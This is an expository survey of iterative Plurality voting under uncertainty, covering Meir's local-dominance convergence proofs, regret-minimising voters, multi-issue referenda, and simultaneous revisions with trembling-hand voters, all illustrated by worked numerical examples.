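Meir replaces the finite electorate with a continuum, so a candidate's score is the share of voters who vote for it. Each voter has her own ranking and her own uncertainty level r. A single ballot has no effect on the scores, but every voter acts as if hers would decide a tie. She doesn't know who would win the tie without her. After each poll, any group of voters may move at the same time. They don't coordinate, and each acts as if nobody else were moving.

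The continuum makes it easier to determine who can win, because voters with the same r always see the same possible winners. In a finite electorate, two such voters may see different ones, because each leaves out her own ballot.

With the multiplicative distance, each score may be off by a factor of up to 1 + r, so candidate c is a possible winner for a voter exactly when

s(c) ≥ s(leader)/(1 + r)².

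In the poll with 45% for a, 40% for b and 15% for c, a voter with r = 0.15 has a threshold of 45/1.3225, or about 34%. She thinks that only a or b can win, so if she supports c, she moves to whichever of the two she prefers. She would stay with c if r were 0.05, because her threshold would be 40.8% and she would think that only a can win. She would also stay if r were 0.8, because her threshold would be 13.9% and she would think that all three can win.

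Meir chose this distance partly because of work by Tversky and Kahneman on how people judge variation. They found that people expect the number of girls born each day to vary by the same percentage in large and small hospitals, although the percentage is smaller in large ones.

### Which moves are possible

Meir distinguishes weak and strict local-dominance voters. A weak voter may switch to any undominated ballot that dominates her current one. A strict voter chooses the one among these whose candidate she likes best.

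1. Any two possible winners tie for the lead in at least one state the voter thinks possible.
2. She moves only to a possible winner, and only if she likes some other possible winner less.
3. If she leaves a possible winner, she prefers the new candidate. In addition, either the old candidate was her least favourite possible winner, or the new one is already leading, alone or in a tie.

For the first fact, we multiply the lower of the two candidates' scores by 1 + r, set the other score to the same value, and divide all remaining scores by 1 + r. In the poll, with r = 0.15, this gives a and b 46% each and c 13%. These scores total more than 100%, which the model allows because each score can be wrong independently of the others.

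A voter who sees only one possible winner can't change the outcome, so no ballot dominates her current one. If she sees several, a vote for her favourite among them dominates a vote for her least favourite among them or for any candidate who can't win, so she casts neither of those votes.

For the third fact, suppose she votes for x and likes another possible winner, z, less. In a tie between x and z, her vote keeps z from winning. If she moves to y, z may win, unless y is part of the tie too. We can lower y's score enough to keep it out of the tie, except when y is currently leading. She must also prefer y to x, or she would be worse off in a tie between x and y. If there is no such z, then x is her least favourite possible winner, and the second fact implies that she prefers y.

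The exception for a leading candidate is rare. Meir mentions it only for r = 0, but it can also occur for larger r if a score lies exactly on the threshold. Apart from such borderline scores, a voter who moves always chooses her favourite possible winner. A vote for any other possible winner could defeat her favourite in a tie that her old ballot would not have affected, so it doesn't dominate the old ballot.

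Weak and strict moves therefore differ only in borderline cases. Meir describes weak voters as free to choose any possible winner except their least favourite, a broader choice than the definition allows. The convergence proof also covers voters with this extra freedom, because it uses only the second and third facts.

### Voters who change back

If all voters have the same r and start by voting truthfully, a candidate who drops out of contention never returns, and each voter's ballot only moves down her ranking. Meir shows that this remains true in the continuum when groups move together, and even if the common r falls over time. It is no longer true when voters have different values of r, as in the following electorate.

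| Share of voters | Ranking | r |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | a, b, c, d | 0.2 |
| 30% | b, a, c, d | 0.2 |
| 14% | c, b, a, d | 0.2 |
| 8% | c, b, a, d | 0.15 |
| 20% | d, c, b, a | 0.2 |

Everyone starts truthfully, and after each poll all voters who have a move make it.

| Scores of a, b, c, d (%) | Threshold for r = 0.15 | Threshold for r = 0.2 | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 30, 22, 20 | 22.7 | 20.8 | the 8% move from c to b, and d's supporters move to c |
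| 28, 38, 34, 0 | 28.7 | 26.4 | the 8% move from b back to c |
| 28, 30, 42, 0 | 31.8 | 29.2 | a's supporters move to b |
| 0, 58, 42, 0 | 43.9 | 40.3 | none |

The 8% leave c because it is just below their threshold. The other supporters of c have the same ranking but a slightly higher r, so they stay. Then d's supporters bring c back into contention. In the second poll, the 8% think only b or c can win, so b is now their least favourite possible winner and they return to c. We therefore can't prove convergence by counting how far each ballot moves down its voter's ranking.

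### Why there is no cycle

The proof instead uses the lowest score in a supposed cycle. Let R be the set of candidates who gain or lose votes during the cycle, let s\* be the lowest score any of them ever has, and let a\* be the candidate with this score.

Voters who leave a\* must return before the cycle is complete, so somebody joins a\* later. Until then its score stays at s\*, because it can't go any lower. Let j be one of the next voters to join a\*, and let x be the candidate she leaves.

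The second fact implies that a\* is a possible winner for j at that moment. Every other candidate in R has at least as many votes, so all of them, including x, are possible winners for her too. The third fact then implies that either x is her least favourite possible winner or a\* is leading.

Suppose first that x is j's least favourite possible winner, so it is also her least favourite candidate in R. At some other point in the cycle, j must return to x from some candidate d. When she does, the second fact gives a possible winner z whom she likes less than x. Since z is not in R, its score is the same throughout the cycle.

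- **Case 1: z has at least s\* votes.** Then z was already a possible winner for j when she joined a\*, since it had at least as many votes as a\*. But she likes z less than x, so x was not her least favourite possible winner.
- **Case 2: z has fewer than s\* votes.** Since d is in R, it has at least s\* votes. When j returns to x, d therefore has more votes than z and is also a possible winner for her. By the third fact, she leaves d only for a candidate she prefers. But she likes x least of all the candidates in R.

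Both cases are contradictions, which leaves the other possibility.

- **Case 3: a\* is leading when j joins it.** No candidate in R has fewer votes than a\*, and nobody has more votes than the leader, so all of R are tied at s\*. During the cycle, votes move only between candidates in R, so their total score is constant. Since none of them can fall below s\*, none can rise above it either, and they stay tied for the lead. Every voter who moves thus leaves a possible winner, and by the third fact she always moves to a candidate she prefers. No voter can return to her first ballot this way.

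So there is no cycle. The argument follows one voter and compares candidates' scores only with each other, so the other voters' values of r don't matter. Even j's own r may differ between her two moves. Meir adds that the theorem also holds if voters are indifferent between some candidates, since indifference only removes moves.

With a continuum of voters, voters can keep moving forever even without cycles. Suppose a leads b by 52% to 48%, every voter has r = 0.15, and everyone voting for a prefers b. First 1% of the electorate could move from a to b, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on. Meir therefore divides the electorate into small blocks of a fixed size and assumes that all voters in a block move together. Because there are then finitely many states and no cycles, every sequence of moves ends.

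### What remains true for finite electorates

For a finite electorate, Meir proves that every sequence of weak moves ends if voters move one at a time. Their values of r may differ, and they may start from any ballots. As in the continuum, they don't know how ties will be broken.

The proof needs one extra step, because j now excludes her own ballot when she judges whether x can win. After she moves her vote away from x, its score is still at least s\*, the lowest score in the cycle. Nobody else moved at the same time, so x has at least s\* votes without hers and is a possible winner for her.

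This step fails if another voter can join x at the same time. Voters in a finite electorate who move simultaneously can cycle, and *Trembling toward Duverger* (Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) constructs long cycles of this kind for a related type of voter.

The theorem also depends on the distance, because both versions require that each candidate's score can be wrong independently of the others. This holds under the per-candidate and multiplicative distances. The first fact can fail when r limits the total number of added or removed votes. For example, suppose a, b, c and d have 10, 9, 7 and 6 votes and r = 5. Each is a possible winner, but c and d can't tie for the lead, because this would take at least six added or removed votes.

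Meir leaves open whether voters who use this distance always stop moving. In 2014, Meir and colleagues stated a weaker result, that some order of moves leads from any state to an equilibrium. But Meir later found that the proof relied on a property that holds only when voters start by voting truthfully.

The maximum length of the process is also unknown. When all voters have the same r and start by voting truthfully, no voter moves more than m − 1 times. The general proof gives no such limit, because it only assumes a cycle and derives a contradiction. In the continuum, the total number of moves depends on the size of the blocks, so Meir asks how many times a single voter can move. He conjectures that this number is at most polynomial in the number of candidates.

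### Voters who minimise regret

Local dominance makes voters reluctant to change their ballots. Meir compares it with another rule for decisions without probabilities, under which a voter chooses the ballot that minimizes her largest regret across all the states she thinks possible. Her regret in a state is the difference between the best result she could have brought about and the result she got. Under this rule, her choice does not depend on her current ballot.

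Suppose the possible winners are x, y and z, worth 10, 6 and 0 to a voter. If she votes for x, the worst case is a tie between y and z that z wins. A vote for y would have given her 6, so her regret is 6. If she votes for anyone else, the worst case is a tie between x and z that z wins, and her regret is 10. She therefore votes for x.

The same comparison works for any utilities, because the gap between a voter's second choice and her last is always smaller than the gap between her first and her last. Except when scores are borderline, a voter who minimises regret always votes for her favourite possible winner. In his 2017 survey, Meir lists the same behaviour as a simple heuristic, in which a voter considers only the candidates above her own threshold.

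Again apart from borderline cases, every strict local-dominance move also minimises regret, but the converse is false. If the voter in the example currently votes for y, she stays with y under local dominance, since leaving could let z win, but she moves to x if she minimises regret.

The two rules agree if all voters have the same r, start truthfully and see at least two possible winners. Each voter then always votes either for her favourite possible winner or for a candidate who can't win. Under both rules, she keeps her ballot in the first case and switches to her favourite possible winner in the second. So regret-minimising voters also reach an equilibrium, provided that they keep their ballots once only one candidate can win. Meir leaves open whether they can cycle from other starting states when all voters have the same r.

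When voters have different values of r, there may be no equilibrium. In Meir's example, a and d have 12 fixed votes each, b has 6, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ have none. Each candidate's score can be off by up to r votes, so a possible winner can be at most 2r votes behind the leader. The other voters form four groups.

- A large group with 1.5 votes and r = 2 ranks b first, then a, then the three c's, and d last.
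- Three small groups have 1.2 votes each and r = 6.1. Each ranks its own c first, then b, a and d, and the other two c's last.

(Meir sets r = 6 for the small groups, but this puts some scores exactly on the threshold, where the best ballot depends on the utilities.)

| Large group votes for | Small groups vote for | Scores of a, b, each c, d | Next change |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | their own c | 13.5, 6, 1.2, 12 | small groups (threshold 1.3) move to b |
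| a | b | 13.5, 9.6, 0, 12 | large group (threshold 9.5) moves to b |
| b | b | 12, 11.1, 0, 12 | small groups (threshold −0.2) return to their own c |
| b | their own c | 12, 7.5, 1.2, 12 | large group (threshold 8) returns to a |

No other state is an equilibrium either. If the large group votes for a, no c can reach the small groups' threshold, so all three small groups vote for b, which makes the large group prefer b. If the large group votes for b, each small group votes for its own c, which makes the large group prefer a.

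Under local dominance, the same voters would stop in the second row. The large group would stay with a, because d could win if they left.

Another problem for regret under the added-or-removed-votes distance is that we can't predict a voter's vote from her ranking alone. In the example with scores of 10, 9, 7 and 6 and r = 5, suppose a, b, c and d are worth 3, 4, 5 and 0 to a voter. Her favourite, c, is a possible winner, but a vote for c risks a regret of 4, if d wins a tie against b. A vote for b risks at most 3, since c and d can't tie for first, so she votes for b. If d were worth 2.5 instead of 0, she would vote for c, without changing her ranking.

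Meir cites studies in which people's behaviour in elections fits regret minimisation, but those studies concern whether people vote, not whom they vote for.

### Some states are more likely than others

Under local dominance, a voter considers every state within distance r equally relevant and ignores all others. *Heuristic Voting as Ordinal Dominance Strategies* (Lev, Meir and colleagues, 2019) replaces this single boundary with a series of nested sets, with the more likely states in the inner sets. One ballot ordinally dominates another if it locally dominates the other in at least one of these sets.

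Suppose a poll puts w at 29%, b at 26%, c at 22%, d at 17% and e at 6%, and a voter ranks them e, d, c, b, w. If at most 3% of voters change their votes, only w and b can tie for first, so voting for b dominates every other ballot. If up to 6% may change, c can win too, and voting for c dominates voting for e. With a single boundary at 6%, she would move from e to c, but with both boundaries she moves to b, because b dominates c within the 3% boundary. Lev and colleagues use a graph of the possible ties to extend earlier convergence results to voters with more than one boundary.

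Numerical weights make the model even more flexible. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) represents a voter's beliefs as a set of probability distributions over the scores. In the simplest case, she gives a weight to each of several nested sets, such as 0.5 to the states within one vote of the poll, 0.3 to those within two votes and 0.2 to those within three. She doesn't specify how each set's weight is distributed over its states. A change of ballot counts as +1 in a state where it gives her a better winner, −1 where it gives her a worse one, and 0 otherwise.

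The expected value of a change can range from a lowest to a highest value, depending on how the weight is distributed within each set. Surugue and Destercke consider four criteria for making the change.

- **Pessimistic:** the lowest value is not negative and the highest is positive.
- **Pignistic** (from the Latin for a bet): the expected value is positive when the weight of each set is spread evenly over its states.
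- **Pessimistic–pignistic mixture:** α times the lowest value plus 1 − α times the pignistic value is positive.
- **Hurwicz:** α times the lowest value plus 1 − α times the highest is positive.

If all the weight is on one set, the pessimistic criterion is local dominance. If the voter has a single probability distribution over the scores, all four criteria reduce to ordinary expected value.

Voters who use the pignistic criterion can cycle. One example has ten voters and four candidates, with ties going to the earlier letter. Each voter gives equal weight to the current score vector and the eight vectors that differ from it by one added or removed vote. Voter 2 ranks the candidates c, a, b, d, and voter 8 ranks them d, b, a, c. The other eight voters are split evenly, two per candidate, and don't change their votes.

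| Scores of a, b, c, d | Next change | Better in | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | voter 8 moves from d to b | 3 states | 2 states |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | voter 2 moves from c to a | 4 states | 2 states |
| 3, 3, 2, 2 | voter 8 moves from b to d | 2 states | 1 state |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | voter 2 moves from a to c | 5 states | 2 states |

The last change restores the first row. (The published version has voter 8 move to a instead of b, but the margins it gives fit only a move to b.) Under local dominance, neither voter would move, since each change could give her a worse winner. The cycle doesn't start from the truthful state, in which c would have four votes, so it doesn't show whether such voters can cycle from that state.

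Surugue and Destercke state that if the weights decrease with distance from the poll, voters converge under the pessimistic criterion, and also under both mixtures when α is large enough. The same holds if the weights apply to the rings between the nested sets instead of the sets themselves. For nested sets and the Hurwicz criterion, any α above one half is large enough.

A Hurwicz voter accepts some risk. Suppose α = 0.6 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If a change can only help within one vote of the poll but could either help or hurt within two or three, its value is

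0.5 × 0.4 + (0.3 + 0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.1.

She makes the change, although local dominance with r = 3 would forbid it. When α is above one half, a set contributes positively only if the change can help and can't hurt in that set. So every change she makes satisfies local dominance for some smaller r. This r may vary from move to move, which Meir's proof allows.

Meir's theorem requires that no other ballot dominates the new one, and its proof does not cover the distance Surugue and Destercke use, which is based on added or removed votes. The Hurwicz result follows from his theorem with the per-candidate distance and undominated ballots, but with their distance it depends on the question he left open. The pessimistic result has firmer support when all voters have the same largest r and start truthfully, because the 2014 theorem covers that case.

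Surugue and Destercke attribute the ten-voter cycle to optimism, not to the use of probabilities. They have not yet fitted the model to real votes, and they note that it could easily have too many parameters to estimate.

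## Voting on several issues at once

So far, voters have chosen a single winner, and each voter's ranking of the candidates has stayed the same. When a group decides several questions together, a voter's preference on one question can depend on the answers to the others. This dependence can prevent convergence even if every question has only two options and voters change their votes only when doing so cannot hurt them.

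*Convergence of Multi-Issue Iterative Voting under Uncertainty* (Kavner, Meir and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a wedding planner who lets the guests choose the main course, the wine and the cake. With p yes-or-no issues there are 2ᵖ combinations, and few guests would want to rank them all. Deciding each issue separately by Plurality is simpler, but everybody may hate the result. In an example by Lacy and Niou, the favourites of three voters are (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where 1 means yes, and all three rank (1, 1, 1) last. Each issue gets two yes votes out of three, so (1, 1, 1) wins.

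Revising votes helps here, because if any voter changes one of her yes votes to no, that issue fails and all three voters prefer the new result. If they know the scores, they never return to (1, 1, 1), because each of them likes that result least and so no improving reply leads to it.

In Kavner and colleagues' model, a ballot names one option for each issue, and each voter strictly ranks all combinations of options. A voter may change her vote on only one issue at a time, taking the issues in any order.

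### A car park and a bus line

Kavner and colleagues give a cycle with three voters and two abstract issues. Suppose the issues are whether a village should build a car park and whether it should run a bus line. The voters rank the four combinations as follows.

- Voter 1: bus line only, both, car park only, neither.
- Voter 2: neither, bus line only, both, car park only.
- Voter 3: car park only, both, neither, bus line only.

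Voter 1 always wants the bus line, but she wants the car park only if there is no bus line. Voter 2 never wants the car park, but if the village builds one, she wants a bus line to serve it. Voter 3 wants the car park and opposes the bus line in any case.

| Ballots of voters 1, 2 and 3 | Result | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| bus line, neither, car park | neither | voter 1 adds the car park |
| both, neither, car park | car park only | voter 2 adds the bus line |
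| both, bus line, car park | both | voter 1 drops the car park |
| bus line, bus line, car park | bus line only | voter 2 drops the bus line |

The first row is the truthful state, and the last change leads back to it. In each row, only one voter has an improving reply, and she has only one. Changing the order of moves or restricting the replies therefore cannot end the run, so the game is not even weakly acyclic.

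This depends on the limit of one issue per move. If voter 1 could change both votes in the first row, she could add the car park and drop the bus line. The bus line would then have no votes, voter 2 could not bring it back alone, and the run would end. But voter 1 always wants the bus line, so she has no reason to drop her vote for it.

### Two effects of uncertainty

Under local dominance, each option's score on each issue may be off by up to r votes, independently of the other scores, and r may differ between issues.

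Kavner and colleagues prove that, with two options per issue, more uncertainty about the issue a voter is considering (a larger r for that issue) can only add moves on it, because she may think her vote could decide it. In the same setting, a larger r for another issue can only remove moves on the one she is considering, because she may not know which option she wants.

The reason is that a vote on a yes-or-no issue can matter only by replacing one option with the other. Whether the voter likes the replacement depends only on the results of the other issues. More uncertainty about those results adds combinations in which she might dislike it, while more uncertainty about the issue itself does not. With three or more options, she may also be using her vote to keep out a third option, so a larger r on the same issue can remove a move, as happened in the poll with 45, 40 and 15 votes.

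Cycles can still occur under uncertainty. Kavner (2024), in *Evaluating Strategic Decision-Making with Iterative Voting*, gives an example with 13 voters. Three have voter 1's ranking, five have voter 2's, and four have voter 3's. The last voter prefers both projects, then only the car park, then only the bus line, then neither. Every voter has r = 1 for the car park and r = 2 for the bus line.

An issue needs seven yes votes to pass. A voter considers an issue settled if it has at most 6 − r yes votes or at least 7 + r. The car park (r = 1) is therefore settled at five or fewer yes votes and at eight or more, and the bus line (r = 2) at four or fewer and at nine or more. At exactly these limits, a voter on the winning side can still reopen the issue by changing sides.

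| Votes for the car park | Votes for the bus line | Next changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | the three voters like voter 1 add the car park |
| 8 | 4 | the five voters like voter 2 add the bus line |
| 8 | 9 | the three drop the car park |
| 5 | 9 | the five drop the bus line |

After 16 moves, the voters are back in the truthful state. While the car park has six or seven votes, the five voters who might add or drop the bus line don't know which they want, so they wait. The three voters do the same while the bus line has between five and eight votes. No other moves are possible, so again the run never ends, whatever the order of moves.

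An earlier version of the paper, *Convergence of Iterative Multi-Issue Voting under Uncertainty* (2022), traces such cycles to these borderline scores. The two groups are just large enough to move each issue's score from one limit to the other. If one of the three voters always voted for the bus line alone, the car park would get at most seven votes. It would then remain unsettled, and the five voters would never change their votes.

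### A common order of issues

The first condition that restores convergence limits how a voter's preference on one issue can depend on the results of others. A ranking is O-legal for an order of the issues if the voter's preference on each issue depends only on the results of earlier issues. It is separable if this holds for every order, which means that her preference on each issue is the same whatever the results of the others. The order need not reflect importance, although Kavner and colleagues describe it that way. For example, a voter with separable preferences may care most about the last issue.

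Kavner and colleagues prove that if all voters' rankings are O-legal for the same order and each issue has two options, every run ends, whatever state it starts from. The order must be the same for everyone. In the village, voter 1's ranking is O-legal if the bus line comes first, and voter 2's is O-legal if the car park comes first.

For the proof, suppose there is a cycle, and take the earliest issue on which anyone changes her vote during it. Some voter switches from one option to the other on this issue and later switches back. The results of earlier issues stay the same throughout, and later issues don't affect her preference, so she wants the same option both times. At least one of her switches would therefore make her worse off in a state she thinks possible, which local dominance does not allow. The proof works even if her uncertainty changes between switches, since the actual results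 of the earlier issues are always among those she thinks possible.

The same reasoning gives an upper bound on the length of a run. Each of the n voters changes her vote on the first issue at most once. On any other issue, she can change her vote at most once between two consecutive changes on earlier issues. With p issues, the run therefore takes at most (n + 1)ᵖ − 1 steps, or 195 for 13 voters and two issues.

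The process resembles sequential voting, in which the group votes on one issue at a time and announces each result before the next vote. But the results can differ. If everyone starts by voting for an unpopular option and r is small, nobody thinks her vote matters, so the option wins, even though truthful voters would reject it in a sequential vote.

### A closer look at the issue in question

The second condition allows any preferences but restricts uncertainty. Each voter has two uncertainty levels, a lower one for whichever issue she is considering and a higher one for all the others. Kavner and colleagues call this alternating uncertainty. They imagine that a voter gathers information about an issue before changing her vote on it, and that this information is out of date by the time she considers the issue again. If each issue has two options, every run ends from any starting state under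 this condition too.

The proof again supposes that a cycle exists. Let R be the highest level of uncertainty about other issues among the voters who move in the cycle. A voter with this level changes her vote on some issue and later changes it back, so her preference on that issue must have reversed in between. She moves only if the change is safe for every combination of results she thinks possible. She must therefore have thought some other issue was settled one way at the first move and the other way at the second.

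Some voter must have been the first to change her vote on that other issue between the two moves. When she did, the issue was still settled for anyone with uncertainty R, so to think her vote could matter, she must have had an uncertainty of at least R about that issue and therefore more than R about the others. This contradicts R being the highest level, so there is no cycle.

In the 13-voter example, suppose everyone has r = 1 for the issue she is considering and r = 2 for the other. The first three voters still raise the car park from five votes to eight. The next five now consider the car park settled only if it has nine votes, so they don't know whether they want the bus line, and the run ends.

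Alternating uncertainty thus prevents cycles by making voters less willing to change their votes. They may stop at a result that some of them would change if they knew more about the other issues.

### Large electorates

The 2022 version also has a theorem for a continuum of voters who move in small blocks. If all voters have the same uncertainty about each issue, every run ends, whatever their preferences. A single ballot has no effect on the scores, so there are no borderline cases, and each issue is either settled for everyone or open for everyone. Nobody changes her vote on a settled issue, so it stays settled. A voter who changes her vote on an open issue has no reason to change it back until another issue becomes settled, which can happen at most p times. Each voter therefore makes at most p² moves.

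The later versions replace this theorem with a statement that the two conditions for finite electorates also work in a continuum. They let voters differ in their uncertainty, and the stronger theorem then fails. Suppose the car park and the bus line each have 45% support, 10% of voters have voter 1's ranking, and another 10% have voter 2's. The first group thinks the car park's score may be off by ten percentage points and the bus line's by two, while the second group thinks the reverse. The first group can raise the car park to 55%. The second group considers that result settled and raises the bus line to 55%. The first group then drops the car park, and the second group drops the bus line.

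Differences in uncertainty do not cause cycles when there is only one issue, but here they allow a cycle even without borderline scores. Each group is more uncertain about the issue on which it changes its vote than about the other, which is the opposite of alternating uncertainty.

### More than two options

Neither condition is enough if an issue has four options. In an example by Kavner and colleagues, 15 voters decide a yes-or-no issue and an issue with options a, b, c and d, where ties go to the earlier letter. The vote on the yes-or-no issue is close enough that either outcome is possible. Voter j ranks b and c above a, and a above d, but her preference between b and c depends on the outcome of the yes-or-no issue. Voter k always ranks the options a, d, b, c. Everyone has r = 2 for the yes-or-no issue and r = 1 for the other.

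| Scores of a, b, c, d | Votes of j and k | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 5, 2 | a, a | j moves from a to d |
| 2, 5, 5, 3 | d, a | k moves from a to d |
| 1, 5, 5, 4 | d, d | j moves from d to a |
| 2, 5, 5, 3 | a, d | k moves from d to a |

Voter j can't tell whether to support b or c, so she votes for an option that can't win. In the first row, her vote for a could create a three-way tie with b and c at four votes each, which a would win, so she moves to d, which would lose such a tie. Voter k wants to stop b and c, and only d now has a chance of beating them, so k also moves to d. Now d could win, so j goes back to a.

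The example meets both conditions, because the preferences are O-legal with the yes-or-no issue first and voters are less uncertain about the issue they are changing. All the moves concern one issue, so the example also shows that ordinary Plurality under local dominance can cycle if a voter has no preference order between two of the candidates.

### How often cycles occur

Kavner and colleagues simulated elections with 7, 11, 15 or 19 voters, two to five yes-or-no issues, and r from 0 to 3, the same for all voters and issues. For each of the 64 combinations, they drew 10,000 sets of rankings uniformly at random. Voters started by voting truthfully, and the simulation picked each move at random from all those available. Kavner and colleagues counted any run that reached 50,000 steps as a cycle.

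Only five of the 480,000 elections with uncertainty cycled, but cycles were common without uncertainty. According to the 2022 version, they became more frequent as the number of voters grew with four or five issues, while with two or three issues their number first fell and then rose. Because the moves were random, these counts mostly leave out elections in which a cycle exists but voters can easily leave it.

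A likely reason cycles were so rare is that uncertain voters seldom moved. As r increased, more truthful states were already equilibria, and the remaining runs were shorter. The 2022 version reports that both effects depended roughly on r/√n. This makes sense because the margin on an issue with random votes is typically of order √n, so r/√n indicates how many issues voters consider open. O-legal preferences cannot explain the rarity of cycles. With two issues, a random ranking is O-legal for a given order with probability one half, so seven voters all have O-legal rankings for a common order in only about 1.5% of elections.

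Revising votes raised average welfare, measured by Borda scores, but the gain shrank as r increased. Uncertainty therefore made the process faster and more reliable but reduced the welfare gain. Kavner and colleagues caution that revising votes lowered welfare in some single-issue simulations, and that they themselves tested only uniformly random preferences.

### Optimistic voters

*Voting behavior in one-shot and iterative multiple referenda* (Grandi, Lang and colleagues, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment on how people vote when their preference on one issue depends on the outcome of another. It focuses particularly on choices where one option leads to either the best or the worst payoff and the other leads to one in between. Voter 1 faces such a choice over the car park. If it is rejected, she gets her favourite or least favourite combination, depending on the bus line.

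Participants tended to be optimistic in such situations, and repeating the vote sometimes improved the group's result. This optimism conflicts with local dominance. If optimistic voters also revise their ballots while other issues are undecided, the convergence proofs don't apply to them, and cycles may be more common than in the simulations.

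## Plurality when several voters move at once

In most of the results so far, voters move one at a time, and each sees the effect of the last change before making her own. This suits an online poll but not a political campaign, where thousands of people read the same opinion poll and decide how to vote before the next one appears. Kloeckner (2022) points out in *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* that voters count as moving at once if they can all revise their ballots before anyone sees a new result, even if they don't act at the same instant.

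Voters can move at the same time in two ways. In a simultaneous revision, each voter responds to the same result as if nobody else were moving. In a group move, several voters agree to change their ballots together, and each prefers the new winner to the old one. Simultaneous revisions can cycle because voters don't allow for each other's changes, and group moves can cycle because a group can overturn results that no single voter could change.

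### Two voters who trade ballots

In 2010, Meir and colleagues gave a minimal example of voters changing their votes simultaneously. Candidate c has two fixed votes. Voter 1 ranks the candidates a, b, c, and voter 2 ranks them b, a, c. Ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically.

In the truthful state, c wins with two votes, and a and b have one each. Voter 1 could elect b by joining voter 2, and voter 2 could elect a by joining voter 1. If both switch at once, they swap votes and c wins again, so they can keep swapping forever. Each voter has only one improving reply at every step, so no restriction on replies can prevent the cycle.

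If voter 1 moves alone, the process stops after that move. Candidate b ties with c and wins the tie-break. Voter 2's favourite is now winning, and if voter 1 left b, c would win again.

The cycle doesn't contradict Meir's convergence proof for simultaneous moves, which assumes a continuum of voters.

### Acting as if other ballots might change

Voters in a large electorate rarely have an improving reply, so a model of how they answer polls needs to include some uncertainty. In October 2026, Weigel and colleagues proposed a model in which each voter acts as if every other ballot might change with a tiny probability. The idea comes from the economist Reinhard Selten, who in 1975 imagined players whose hands tremble when they choose a move. Obraztsova, Rabinovich and colleagues applied it to elections in *Trembling Hand Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2016).

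After each poll, a voter removes her own ballot from the scores. She assumes that each remaining ballot stays as it is with probability 1 − p and otherwise switches to another candidate at random. These switches, called trembles, are only imagined. A random draw breaks ties, so she needs numerical utilities. She picks the ballot whose expected utility is highest when p is close enough to zero. Weigel and colleagues prove that exactly one ballot meets this condition if she values no two candidates equally.

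If she can improve the current result, she does so, because for tiny p the published scores are far more likely than all other possibilities together. Otherwise she looks for the smallest number of trembles that would make her vote matter. An outcome that requires k trembles has a probability proportional to pᵏ, so as p shrinks, outcomes that require more trembles become negligible compared with those that require fewer.

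In the poll with 45, 40 and 15 votes, a supporter of c sees scores of 45, 40 and 14. Two trembles from a to b change the first two scores to 43 and 42, and then a vote for b creates a tie. If she prefers a to b, her vote for a first matters after three trembles. A vote for c would matter only after 19 trembles, so she moves to whichever of a and b she prefers. If all 15 supporters of c rank b second, they all move in the first round, and b wins by 55 to 45. Voters who consider trembles never regard the race as settled, whereas under local dominance with r = 5, four of the 15 came to do so and stayed with c.

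Trembles also remove many absurd equilibria. Obraztsova and colleagues show that, with an even number of voters, a unanimous vote for a candidate is stable only if every voter likes that candidate best. Many equilibria remain, however. If a majority prefers a to c and at least three voters prefer c to a, there is an equilibrium in which a wins and only a and c receive votes. The first poll therefore strongly affects which equilibrium the voters reach.

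### When one round is enough

Suppose voters start truthfully, and the runner-up in the first poll has at least four more votes than every lower candidate. Weigel and colleagues prove that after one simultaneous revision, each voter votes for whichever of the leader and runner-up she prefers, and nobody wants to move again.

For the proof, let a and b be the top two candidates. Leaving out one ballot lowers a gap by at most one vote, so every voter sees both at least three votes ahead of the rest. Suppose a voter sees a gap of d votes between a and b. Each tremble from the leader to the other narrows this gap by two, so d/2 trembles, rounded up, are enough to make her vote decide between them.

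The stronger of a and b is at least d + 3 votes ahead of any third candidate, and the same number of trembles can reduce this lead by at most d + 1. This leaves the third candidate at least two votes behind, so her vote cannot bring it to a tie. In all the outcomes that determine her choice, the contest is between a and b, so she votes for the one she prefers.

The supporters of a and b keep their ballots because they started by voting truthfully. Both candidates therefore still have at least four votes, while every other candidate has none. The same argument applies to the next poll, and by now every voter supports whichever of a and b she prefers.

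The result is the same as in a runoff between the two leaders, although nobody has formally eliminated the other candidates. The same result holds if voters think trembles favour some candidates over others, as long as no kind of tremble becomes negligible compared with the rest as p shrinks.

With three candidates, one round is enough if the lead over the last candidate is at least two votes. A lead of one vote is also enough if the gap between the top two candidates is even. If that gap is odd, one round may not be enough, as in an election with nine voters.

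| Number of voters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |

In the first poll, a has 4 votes, b has 3 and c has 2. The supporters of c move to b, since each sees a chance to create a tie between a and b. At the same time, b's three supporters move to a, because they hardly care whether a or b wins but fear c. If one ballot changed from a to c, a vote for b would produce a three-way tie, while a vote for a would make a win.

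The scores in the second poll are 7, 2 and 0. Candidate c is no longer a threat, so b's supporters return to b, who wins by five votes to four. The process then stops, after two rounds instead of one.

Weigel and colleagues also consider N voters whose utilities are drawn independently from the same distribution. They assume only that ties in a voter's utilities have probability zero and that every candidate has some chance of being her favourite. The four-vote condition then fails only if the runner-up is within three votes of the third candidate. When the two are equally popular, the probability of such a near-tie is of order 1/√N, as it is for an exact tie. One round is therefore enough with probability at least 1 − O(N^(−1/2)). If two candidates are strictly more popular than all the others, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially.

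These results require p to be small enough for the given electorate, and Weigel and colleagues do not claim that one value of p works for every N. If each of ten million voters had a one in a thousand chance of casting the wrong ballot, about 10,000 ballots would change, and considering only the outcomes with the fewest trembles would make little sense.

### Cycles when second place is close

Close races for second place can keep voters moving forever. In the simplest example by Weigel and colleagues, voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, b, c, voter 3 ranks them b, c, a, and voter 4 ranks them c, b, a. When everyone votes truthfully, a gets two votes and b and c get one each. Voter 3 then switches to c and voter 4 to b, each hoping to make her second choice tie with a. Because they move at once, their switches cancel out. Each then returns to her favourite, again hoping for a tie, and these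 moves cancel out too. The ballots repeat every two rounds, but the poll never changes, so an observer who sees only the poll would think the voters had settled.

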